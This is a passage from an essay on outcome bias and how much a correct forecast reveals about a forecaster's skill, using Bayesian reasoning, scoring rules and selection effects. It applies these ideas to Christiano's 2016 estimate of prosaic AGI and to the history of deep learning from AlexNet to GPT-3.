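The last experiment tested how far people would trust someone after seeing a result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other, the mystery deck. In some versions, the other student first drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the evenly split deck.

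Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck contains many black cards, whereas a red one is a reason to stay with it. The student who lost and switched had therefore reasoned better than the student who won and switched, but participants preferred the winner. Of the 29 who saw the student win, 13 became more willing to let them decide and one became less willing. Of the 29 who saw the student lose, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

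Outcome bias has held up better than Fischhoff's second experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* used the bypass case with 692 people online. Each saw only one version, so nobody could compare the successful operation with the failed one or repeat an earlier answer to look consistent. The effect sizes were between 0.77 and 1.1, so a random person who read about a success would rate the decision higher than a random person who read about a failure roughly 71 to 78 per cent of the time. The effect size was 0.64 even among people who said outcomes should not count.

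### When a result is fair evidence

People sometimes have good reason to judge decisions by their results. A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning but can find out that an unusual number of the surgeon's patients died, and would be right to choose someone else. Baron and Hershey accept this. Their participants didn't need the result to judge the decision because they already knew everything the decision-maker knew, which is rare outside a laboratory. If all we know is that a space shuttle exploded, we can reasonably suspect that somebody made a bad decision. Results are especially useful when people have a reason to misrepresent what they knew, because it is easier to invent a good argument afterwards than to change what happened.

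We can also learn about the world from results. Drawing a red card from a mystery deck is evidence that the deck contains many red cards, which should affect the next bet, but it doesn't show that the person who made the last bet knew this. Similarly, we have learned a lot about neural networks from the success of deep learning, and someone who concludes that they were always going to work may be right. But a sceptic in 2008 couldn't have had evidence that arrived in 2020, and deserves blame only for misjudging the evidence available at the time or for not looking for it.

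Using a result to judge a decision is therefore sound when the judge can't see something relevant about the decision, such as private evidence or skill in weighing it, and good reasoners are more likely than bad ones to get that result. It is a bias when the judge can already see everything relevant, when skill makes no difference to the result, or when the judge's opinion moves further than the evidence warrants. How far it should move depends on how much more likely the result was for good reasoners than for bad ones.

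Forecasting AI meets both conditions to some extent. People who understand the subject have an advantage, unlike in roulette, and nobody writes down everything that influenced a forecast. Christiano's 2016 essay gives most of his reasons, and a reader can assess those without waiting for the result. But it also contains guesses, such as the factor of 10 for early AI, that may draw on experience he didn't describe. The success of neural networks is some evidence about the unstated part of his judgement of where AI was going, but little evidence about the factor of 10.

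When a person left no record of their reasons, we have little except the result to judge them by, and it can easily mislead us. The researcher who had watched neural networks improve and the one who followed the fashion made the same prediction in 2016 and got the same result, so somebody who knew only this would have to think equally well of both.

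## What one outcome can show about judgement

An observer who can't see the reasons behind a forecast can still learn something about the forecaster's judgement from whether the forecast came true. The observer can calculate how much using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, if they can estimate how often good and bad forecasters would each have been right.

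### One success

Suppose three paradigms are competing to produce the most capable AI, and an observer thinks a certain forecaster is as likely to be skilled as to be guessing. A skilled forecaster has a 60 per cent chance of picking the winning paradigm, and a guesser has one chance in three. (All these numbers are invented.) The forecaster picks the winner. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable this success is for a skilled forecaster than for a guesser, is

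$$\frac{0.60}{1/3} = 1.8$$

By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With a ratio of 1.8, even odds become 1.8 to 1, a probability of 1.8/2.8, or about 64 per cent.

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 90 researchers, 45 are skilled and 45 are guessing. If 27 of the skilled researchers and 15 of the guessers choose the winning paradigm, then 27 of the 42 who were right, or 64 per cent, are skilled.

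A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.6, because a skilled forecaster fails 40 per cent of the time and a guesser 67 per cent. When someone backs a losing paradigm, the observer's estimate of the chance that they are skilled therefore falls only from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. After one success and one failure, the estimate is 52 per cent, close to where it began.

Five successes in a row are much stronger evidence. If they are independent, meaning that one success does not make the next more likely for a forecaster of given skill, the ratio is 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 18.9. The probability of skill then rises to about 95 per cent.

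| Assumptions | Likelihood ratio for one success | Chance of skill after one success | After five independent successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.8 | 64% | 95% |
| Observer starts with a 10% chance of skill | 1.8 | 17% | 68% |
| Observer starts with an 80% chance of skill | 1.8 | 88% | 99% |
| Skilled forecasters are right 40% of the time | 1.2 | 55% | 71% |
| Skilled forecasters are always right | 3 | 75% | Over 99% |
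| Only two paradigms, so guessers are right half the time | 1.2 | 55% | 71% |
| Ten paradigms, but skilled forecasters are still right 60% of the time | 6 | 86% | Over 99% |

With three paradigms, one success can't raise even odds that a forecaster has skill above 75 per cent, because a guesser is right a third of the time. The last row is the most favourable to a successful forecaster but also the least realistic, since a longer list of paradigms would make the choice harder for skilled people too.

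How often skilled people are right depends partly on how predictable the subject is. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, distinguish forecasts that fail for lack of information or a good model from those that fail because the system is inherently unpredictable. They tried to predict how widely Twitter users would share particular posts. Even with an unusually large amount of data, their best models explained less than half of the variation. Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019), in *The fair reward problem*, reproduce a scale of activities with chess at the skill end and roulette at the luck end. Nobody has measured where predicting the future of AI falls on this scale. If it is closer to roulette than most researchers think, the row in which skilled people are right 40 per cent of the time may be the most realistic.

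Comparing a forecaster with a guesser also overstates the evidence of skill, because few people choose a research paradigm at random and many follow the fashion. If the fashionable paradigm wins half the time, followers are right half the time, and the ratio of a skilled forecaster's chance of being right to a follower's is only 1.2. Somebody who backed neural networks in 2005, when most of the field was working on something else, is easier to distinguish from a follower than somebody who backed them in 2016.

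### Scoring a probability

So far the forecaster has only picked a winner, but Christiano gave a probability. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a mathematician's introduction to scoring rules, explains the two most common rules.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

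| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the event happens, the person who said 50 per cent scores far better than the other two under both rules. The gap in Brier scores between 5 and 10 per cent is only about 0.09, compared with 0.56 between 10 and 50 per cent. The gap in log scores between 5 and 10 per cent is 0.69, because the log score depends on the ratio of the probabilities, which is 2. This ratio of 2 is also the likelihood ratio, so an observer who had given these two forecasters equal weight should now give the one who said 10 per cent twice the weight of the other.

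Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect to do best by stating their true credence. Suppose someone's credence is p but they announce q. Their expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecast doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for announcing a number other than the forecaster's credence, and it is zero only when q equals p. Someone whose credence is 10 per cent expects a score of 0.09 if they say so and 0.25 if they say 50 per cent. They may regret saying 10 per cent if the event happens, but given their credence it was still the right forecast to give.

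When there are more than two possible outcomes, the ranking of forecasters can depend on the scoring rule. MacKay's example is a football match that Brazil might win, draw or lose. One person gives these results probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and another gives them 55, 45 and 0. With three outcomes, the Brier score adds the squares of the three gaps between forecast and result, then halves the total. If Brazil wins, the first person scores 0.19 and the second 0.20, so the first does slightly better, because lower is better. The second person gets the better log score, having given the actual result a higher probability. If the three outcomes were paradigms, a forecaster could similarly lose on the Brier score because of how they divided the remaining probability between the two losing paradigms. Anyone who had given neural networks no chance at all would get an infinitely bad log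 score.

Christiano's ">10%" has no exact score under either rule because it doesn't specify an upper limit. If the event happens, his Brier score could be anywhere from 0 to almost 0.81. If it doesn't, the score could be anywhere from just above 0.01 to 1.

If prosaic AGI arrives, he will have done better than anyone who gave it 10 per cent or less. Against a sceptic who said 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio in favour of his opinion would be more than 2. Against a colleague who said 30 per cent, the ratio could be anywhere from about a third to a little over 3, so nobody could tell which of them had done better. Strictly speaking, none of these forecasts can be scored until AGI arrives.

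Forecasters sometimes benefit from this sort of vagueness. Crossing Wall Street's *A 40% Chance* quotes a market strategist, Peter Tchir, on why it is attractive to give an event a 40 per cent chance. If it happens, you can say you told everyone it might, and if it doesn't, you can say you only called it a strong possibility. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies who forecasts well, complains there about phrases such as "distinct possibility". A plain 40 per cent is less evasive than Tchir suggests, because anyone can score it, with a squared error of 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. Christiano's phrase is more precise than "distinct possibility" but less precise than a number. It rules out any probability of 10 per cent or less, but his supporters can still claim a success if prosaic AGI arrives and point to the modest wording if it never does.

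### How many forecasts are enough

Even an exact score on one question depends mostly on luck. Suppose every event in a contest has a true probability of 50 per cent. One forecaster knows this and always says 50, while another always says 60, which is 10 percentage points too high. The first scores 0.25 every time, where lower is better. The second scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.26. The error adds only 0.01 to the second forecaster's average score, while luck raises or lowers their score on each question by 0.10. On a single question, the worse forecaster has an even chance of winning.

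The luck averages out over many questions, but slowly, because its typical effect on the average score shrinks with the square root of their number. After 100 questions that effect is 0.01, as large as the error's effect, and MacKay calculates that the worse forecaster still gets the better score about 16 per cent of the time. That share falls to about 2 per cent after 400 questions, when luck's typical effect is 0.005.

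In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so MacKay also gives a test for comparing two forecasters. If their probabilities typically differ by about 10 points, a gap of more than 0.02 between their average scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He applies the same margin, as a rule of thumb, to a contest he won, in which the mathematics department at York invited people to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay used rough estimates and finished 0.002 ahead of a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds. He concludes that he had probably been lucky, and he did much worse in later contests, when other people began using football statistics.

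*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest with 511 registered participants, of whom 57 submitted probabilities for all 64 matches. A statistical model came first. To find out how much this result showed about the model's skill, the researchers simulated the tournament 100,000 times, assuming that the model's probabilities were exactly right. Even then, the model came first in only 28 per cent of the simulations.

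The researchers then simulated longer contests. The model needed about 576 matches to have a 95 per cent chance of winning. The third-place entry, an average of betting odds, would have needed about 1,024 matches even if its probabilities had been the true ones.

The study also tested a strategy that copied, before each match, the forecast of whichever participant had the best score so far. This strategy finished 40th in a ranking of 71, while a plain average of everyone's forecasts tied for 12th. One tournament is too small a sample to settle which strategy is better, as the study's simulations imply. But people who want to defer to whoever was right about deep learning are proposing something close to copying the leader, based on the equivalent of one match.

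Telling a good forecaster from a poor one takes fewer questions than telling two good ones apart. In the example with three paradigms, a skilled forecaster is right 60 per cent of the time and a guesser 33 per cent. If a forecaster is initially 50 per cent likely to be skilled, 12 correct picks out of 20 would raise that to about 95 per cent. Five correct picks in a row would do the same, but a skilled forecaster would manage that only about 8 per cent of the time. Most researchers get only one or two independent chances in a career to predict which paradigm will produce the most capable AI.

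Forecasts on other subjects can supply some of the missing evidence. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that economic forecasters differ systematically in accuracy. Those who do well on one economic variable tend to do well on others, which suggests that skill carries over to related questions. But some forecasters do relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones, so a good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead may be a poor guide to who would foresee a change of paradigm.

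### Successes that are not independent

A supporter of the prosaic bet could object that deep learning has succeeded many times. Neural networks beat a Go champion in 2016, wrote fluent text by 2020 and became popular assistants in 2022, and each of these successes surprised some people. If ten such milestones counted as separate successful forecasts, the ratio of 1.8 would be raised to the tenth power, giving about 357, which would make skill almost certain.

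Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the successes are independent, but these all depended on neural networks continuing to improve with more data and computing power. Anyone who was right about that, for good or bad reasons, would have been right about most of what followed.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this situation. Take n results that vary equally, with the same correlation r between every pair, where 0 means that the results are unrelated and 1 means that they always move together. If each has a variance of σ² (a measure of how widely it varies), their average has a variance of

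$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n}$$

The average of m independent results would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent results that would carry the same information:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Ten milestones with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent milestones. Adding more equally correlated milestones hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

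Raising 1.8 to the power of 1.2 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would move an observer from even odds to about 67 per cent instead of nearly 100. This is an approximation, because the formula describes averages, not unbroken runs of correct forecasts. The result also depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody has measured. The ten milestones would count as about 1.8 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and about 3.6 at 0.2.

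The correlation may be high, because the successes share a cause and because earlier ones may have helped to produce later ones. Sornette and colleagues describe the economist Brian Arthur's theory that when a technology improves as more people adopt it, a small early lead can grow until the technology dominates its market. If this happened with neural networks, the victory at Go helped to attract the money and engineers behind the language models. But success at a board game did not guarantee success at general conversation. Someone could have expected the first and doubted the second, and a forecaster who correctly distinguished between them would deserve extra credit.

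The same reasoning applies to people who were wrong. A sceptic who underestimated neural networks at Go, writing and programming may have made one mistake about scaling, whose consequences took years to appear, rather than a long series of separate mistakes. Still, being surprised again for the same reason would be a new error, because the sceptic should have learned from the early surprises.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

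The calculations so far assume that the observer chose the forecaster before knowing the result. In practice, people usually notice forecasters because they turned out to be right.

If rival camps of researchers back every paradigm that could win, one camp is certain to be right, even if its members chose at random. Among the 90 researchers described earlier, 42 picked the winner when half of them were skilled. If none had been skilled, about 30 would still have picked it. Both cases produce a winning camp, whose members could probably write thoughtful essays explaining why they had expected to win. The existence of a winning camp therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that any camp had skill.

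In AI, most of the obvious possibilities had serious supporters, including hand-coded logic, probabilistic models, brain emulation and neural networks. If brain emulation had come first, people would now admire its supporters' foresight.

Being in the winning camp is still some evidence of an individual's skill. Skilled people were more likely to join it, so membership multiplies the odds of skill by 1.8. But the starting odds have to come from somewhere else. If 45 of the 90 were skilled, 64 per cent of the winning camp is skilled. If only nine were, the winning camp contains about five skilled people and 27 guessers, so 17 per cent of it is skilled. There is a winning camp in both cases, so we can't infer from its existence which case is true. Knowing its size before the result would help a little, because skilled people would have made it larger, but so would people following a fashion.

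Selection can make even a long record look better than it is. A guesser with three options each time has a one in 243 chance of being right five times in a row, so about four in 1,000 guessers will manage it. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 commentators are guessing and 10 are skilled. On average, about four guessers and fewer than one skilled commentator will have a perfect record, so someone who picks a commentator with a perfect record will pick a guesser about five times out of six.

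People can also select among one person's forecasts. Somebody who guesses on ten questions with three options each has a 98 per cent chance of being right at least once, and a skilled forecaster's chance is almost 100 per cent. One success quoted without the other nine results is therefore almost no evidence of skill. Martin and colleagues point out that researchers have long understood in theory that isolated predictions can't give a reliable estimate of accuracy, especially when selected afterwards, but that many published claims ignore this.

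This objection applies less to Christiano than to most. His research programme depended on this forecast, so nobody had to search through his writings to find one that came true. But he was one of many people who wrote about the future of AI before 2017, and he would get much less attention today if another paradigm had become dominant.

### Correct forecasts of rare events

Observers who look only at dramatic events can even prefer the worse forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each outcome is a number, usually within one or two points of zero, made by adding a part that a forecaster could know to a part that nobody could. An ideal forecaster knows the first part and reports it. An extremist knows the same part but always adds 2.5 before reporting it.

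Over 10,000 outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. When only the largest 5 per cent of outcomes were counted, the ideal forecaster's average error rose to 1.35 and the extremist's fell to 1.16. Anyone who checked the forecasts only after something extreme had happened would have thought the extremist was the better forecaster.

Similarly, in public life, people praised the economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn people before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

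Judging forecasters by a single outcome also gives them a reason to exaggerate. As *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains, somebody who predicts a financial crisis every year attracts little notice while the economy is doing well, and benefits greatly when a crisis comes. MacKay describes a similar incentive in contests with a single prize. Towards the end, a player in second or third place who thinks a result is 55 per cent likely may do better to claim that it is certain, because an honest forecast won't close the gap. A research field that admires only whoever was most boldly right creates much the same incentive.

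Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting a rare event can be a sign of poor judgement. They define forecasting ability as average accuracy over many forecasts. Because extreme outcomes are rare, a forecaster who considers all the available information will seldom predict one. Someone who overreacts to striking news will predict them often, and so will be right about them more often.

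Suppose that five out of 100 new products become big hits. A careful forecaster predicts two hits and is right about one, making five mistakes (one false alarm and four missed hits). A reckless forecaster predicts 30 hits and is right about three, making 29 mistakes (27 false alarms and two missed hits). An observer meets one of the two, with an equal chance of it being either, and learns only that this person correctly predicted a particular hit. That success lowers the chance that the person is the careful forecaster from 50 per cent to 25.

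Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments and on data from the *Wall Street Journal*, which regularly collected forecasts of inflation, unemployment and similar quantities from about 50 economists. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) describes the test on the *Journal* data. Denrell and Fang used forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. Economists with a better record of predicting extreme outcomes had a worse record overall. The economist with the highest number and proportion of correct extreme forecasts had by far the worst overall record.

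Sung Won Sohn was running a bank when he visited a clothing company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He concluded that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation in 2005, when most economists expected both to be lower. He came first in a newspaper's ranking of forecasters. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports that he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

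Keohane adds the example of Nouriel Roubini, an economist who became famous for warning in 2006 of the coming financial crisis. In January 2009 Roubini predicted that oil would stay below $40 all year, but it ended the year at almost $80. In March he predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would fall below 600, but it finished the year above 1,100. Keohane chose these failures to illustrate the argument, so they are a selected sample too.

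A critic on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects to how Denrell and Fang measured extreme forecasting. According to the critic, they found a correlation of 0.53 between this measure and an economist's average error, and this was bound to happen because people who often depart from the average will often be far from the truth. The criticism is fair if the correlation is supposed to reveal something surprising about economists, but it weakens the practical advice less. An investor deciding whom to trust needs to know that bold forecasters are usually less accurate, even if the reason is partly arithmetic.

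The critic's other objection, that three years of data are too few, is more serious. The period contained no financial crisis, so cautious forecasters had an advantage. The Cleveland paper found that some people do relatively better in volatile periods, so the ranking might have changed in 2008. Warwick Business School quotes Denrell as saying that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. That is also too general. It is true when reckless forecasters are common and make many more predictions than careful ones, but two successes from someone who has made only two bold predictions in a lifetime would be much better evidence of judgement.

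### A forecast of more than 10 per cent

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports that Fang extends the warning to people who predict a wildly successful new technology. Deep learning is such a technology, so the argument might seem to count against Christiano.

The study's definition of an extreme forecast is hard to apply to him because it was designed for quantities such as inflation, where a forecast can be 20 per cent above the average. If other researchers in 2016 gave prosaic AGI an average probability of 5 per cent, a forecast of 12 per cent would count as extreme because it is more than twice the average, even though it is a modest claim. If the average was 40 per cent, the same forecast would be extreme because it is so low, and he would count as a doubter.

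Denrell and Fang's explanation is more useful here than their definition. They are suspicious of people who see one vivid signal, such as a shortage of expensive jeans, and predict something improbable without considering how rarely such things happen. Christiano did not predict that prosaic AGI would happen, and he based his estimate mainly on 30 years of learning algorithms, so he looks more like a careful forecaster than a reckless one. A sceptic could reply that he published the estimate eight months after a neural network's famous victory at Go, which was itself a vivid signal. But someone carried away by that victory would probably have given a figure higher than 10 per cent, or at least argued that a higher one was justified.

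His caution can look like poor judgement, however, if people judge by one result. Suppose that 20 proposed technologies each have a 15 per cent chance of success, and three succeed. A careful forecaster gives each a 15 per cent chance, and an enthusiast gives each 90 per cent. On any of the three successes, the enthusiast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the careful forecaster gets 0.72. Over all 20, the enthusiast's average is 0.69 and the careful forecaster's is 0.13. An observer who saw only one of the successes would wrongly conclude that the enthusiast had the better judgement.

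The suspicion applies more to people who were sure in 2016 that neural networks would lead to AGI within a few years. They were bolder than Christiano, and people may now remember them as more far-sighted, even though AGI did not come as soon as they expected. Because Christiano claimed so little, most of Denrell and Fang's criticism doesn't apply to him, but he can also get only modest credit for the success of neural networks. To know whether he resembles the careful forecaster, an observer would have to see what probabilities he gave to things that didn't happen.

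## Could the success of deep learning have been foreseen?

Christiano's forecast was modest. To find out whether a careful person in 2016 had grounds for a bolder one, we have to look at what the evidence supported when it first appeared. We tend to remember the successes that led to today's systems, so it helps to ask what else each one could have led to.

### Image recognition in 2012

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare object-recognition programs. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin. According to Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a graduate student trained it on two gaming graphics cards, in a computer that would have cost perhaps $1,500.

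Most of the ideas behind deep learning were old. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates the first version of backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter, to 1963. LeCun and colleagues used it to train layered networks on images in 1989. Researchers had mainly lacked computing power and labelled data.

A careful person in 2012 could have concluded that people had underrated neural networks, and that cheaper computers would probably make them better. But AlexNet could only sort photographs into categories, after training on more than a million that people had labelled. It did not show that neural networks could reason, plan or hold a conversation.

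Neural networks' success at image recognition was weak evidence that they could lead to AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they were certain to master image recognition if they could lead to AGI, and had a 50 per cent chance of mastering it if they couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who had given neural networks a 5 per cent chance of leading to AGI should have raised it to about 10 per cent.

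Some people had expected more, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that AI would advance quickly once enough computing power cost about $1,000. He thought supercomputers would be powerful enough earlier, but that their owners would reserve them for subjects such as physics. He expected affordable machines to reach a level between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s, and to rival humans in the 2020s.

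Gwern thinks events have matched this timetable. Moravec's point about who would get to use the supercomputers was specific, and AlexNet fits it well. The comparison with animals is harder to check, since nobody knows how to tell whether a program that labels photographs is as intelligent as a lizard.

### A survey from 2012 and 2013

Shortly after AlexNet's victory, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking which research approaches might contribute the most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied: 72 participants in conferences on AGI, 43 from PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 members of a Greek AI association, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in the field. PT-AI's results page lists 107 of the 170 as computer scientists.

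Respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked. The table omits five of them.

| Approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine modules for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that researchers discover by modelling the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
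| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a physical or simulated body) | 34.9% |
| Methods that are completely unknown at present | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever work | 17.8% |
| Bayesian nets (a kind of probabilistic model) | 2.6% |

Neural networks came fourth, so they were hardly forgotten. But few respondents can have thought neural networks were enough, because the average respondent chose nearly five options. Anyone who expected scaling to produce AGI would presumably have ticked neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. At most 35.5 per cent of respondents can have ticked all three, and the true figure may be far lower.

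Many more people thought neural networks would be useful than thought they would be the main ingredient of advanced AI. This explains how Gwern can claim that in 2010 everybody who genuinely believed in deep learning would have fitted into a medium-sized conference room.

Christiano guessed that someone in 1990 could have given a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the family of designs he called prosaic AGI. If we count every tick in the survey as one vote, neural networks received about 8 per cent of the votes, and the three scaling options together received about 24 per cent. These shares make his guess plausible but don't confirm it, because they measure something different. Someone who ticked both neural networks and cognitive science may have meant that AGI needed both, which would count against prosaic AGI. The survey also took place more than 20 years after 1990.

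Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the particular options, and included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates. The mix of groups affected the result for at least one option. Among the AGI conference participants, 46 per cent chose brain emulation, while none of the most-cited authors did.

### Go in 2016

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 showed that neural networks could do more than recognise things. Strong Go players often choose moves by a feel for the position that they can't put into rules, and programmers had spent years trying to write such rules. Sutton argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that these efforts proved irrelevant or worse once researchers used large-scale search and let programs learn by playing themselves. By 2016 deep learning had also improved speech recognition, so a careful person could see one family of methods succeeding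 at several very different problems.

But Go is an unusually convenient problem. The rules never change, a computer can simulate the game perfectly, and it is always clear who has won. A program can easily play millions of games against itself, whereas a robot learning to scramble eggs would have to practise on real eggs and have someone judge the results. AlphaGo also relied on a conventional search through possible moves, so people who wanted to combine neural networks with other techniques could also cite its victory as support for their approach.

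On this evidence, Christiano's figure of more than 10 per cent was easy to defend in November 2016, and 30 per cent would have been reasonable. A figure well above 50 per cent would have been hard to justify, because no neural network could yet hold a sensible conversation or learn a new task from a description. The victory at Go may also have made reinforcement learning look like the obvious route to advanced AI, which turned out to be the least accurate part of Christiano's picture.

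Gwern complains that between 2014 and 2016 eminent researchers routinely warned of an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest after too much hype, and that few have since admitted their mistake. This is a fair criticism of those who said that brute force could not work, but less fair to those who only doubted that it would, since several earlier fashions in AI had ended in such a winter.

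### Language models in 2019

By 2019 researchers had begun to measure how performance depends on scale. Many found a power law, in which error falls by the same percentage each time the amount of data doubles. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, reported this pattern across a broad range of applications, but noted that the field had not yet concluded that most applications should follow it. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) traces evidence that more data helps back to a 2001 study of language by Banko and Brill. Anyone who looked for this evidence could have found it, so it counts against those who never looked, if they are judged by what they could reasonably have known.

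The most striking new system was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs. It learned to do this just by predicting the next piece of text, so nobody had to label the data, and the same network could attempt many tasks, such as summarising an article. This removed one of the main doubts from 2012. But GPT-2 still became incoherent in longer passages, and nobody knew whether a larger model would fix this.

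Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published his essay a month later. He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly made the mistake of building their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but then their progress stalled, and others eventually overtook them using search or learning, which improve as computers get cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

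The history in Sutton's essay is persuasive, but he chose the examples and didn't list any problems where extra computing power had achieved little. His lesson also favours search and learning in general, so a reader could have accepted all of it and still expected AGI to come from something other than a language model. The essay did not settle the matter even among senior researchers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, within a week.

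Opinion inside the leading laboratories was also divided. In *What just happened?*, Ngo recalls Jan Leike arguing in a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away because scaling would work. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at DeepMind except Shane Legg sympathised with this view. Dario Amodei had written a long document making a similar case at OpenAI in about 2018, but he never released it, so outsiders could not assess his argument.

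Ngo is relying on memory, but what DeepMind did at the time supports him. The company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need some kind of body. Legg had founded a team to work on AGI directly, and it trained programs to control characters in simulated worlds. The team planned one world where the characters would hunt and eat each other, to repeat aspects of evolution. It consisted mostly of engineers because it couldn't find enough research scientists who wanted to focus on AGI.

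In 2020 Gwern, writing as an outsider, attributed to DeepMind a "weak scaling hypothesis", the view that researchers would have to discover the right algorithm for each part of a mind before making each part very large. This view was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2019. DeepMind's researchers knew as much about neural networks as anyone, and if most of them did not expect scaling to be enough, a careful outsider could hardly have been sure it would be.

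### The public case in 2020

In January 2020 the case became much more precise. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured each model's loss, which is the average logarithmic score of its predictions with the sign reversed, so lower is better. With enough data and a model of the best size, the loss depended on the computing power C used in training:

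$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here C_c is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much computing power, or about a million times. An optimist could point out that progress had become predictable, and a sceptic could reply that the same formula implied it would be expensive.

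Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude (a factor of over ten million), and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that they were ending. They also said that performance must level off eventually. A more general formula allows for this:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$$

The first term is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much computing power is used, while a and α describe how fast the loss approaches it. If the floor is low, we can't tell exactly where it is from measurements far above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a scaling law is a local description of the data, not a universal theorem.

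What a lower loss would mean in practice was even less certain. OpenAI tested this in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often do a task it hadn't been trained for when given a few examples in its prompt. Gwern, who had expected the gains to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* in response and has revised it since. The essay defends the view that intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied enough experience at a large enough scale.

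The central argument is that a model must learn to understand text to predict it very well. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to correct each guess. Using letter frequencies reduces this to about 5, and using words and grammar reduces it further. At 1 to 2 bits, the text sounds human for a few sentences. People achieve about 0.7. Gwern argues that gaining the last fraction of a bit requires most of what we call understanding. A model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she" improves by less than 0.02 bits per character on one that guesses, yet any reader would notice the difference.

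This argument explains why small improvements might matter, but it doesn't show that a neural network can make them. Gwern knew the argument before GPT-3 but found it unconvincing, because the task might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large models. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted numerically that GPT-3's new abilities would appear at that size.

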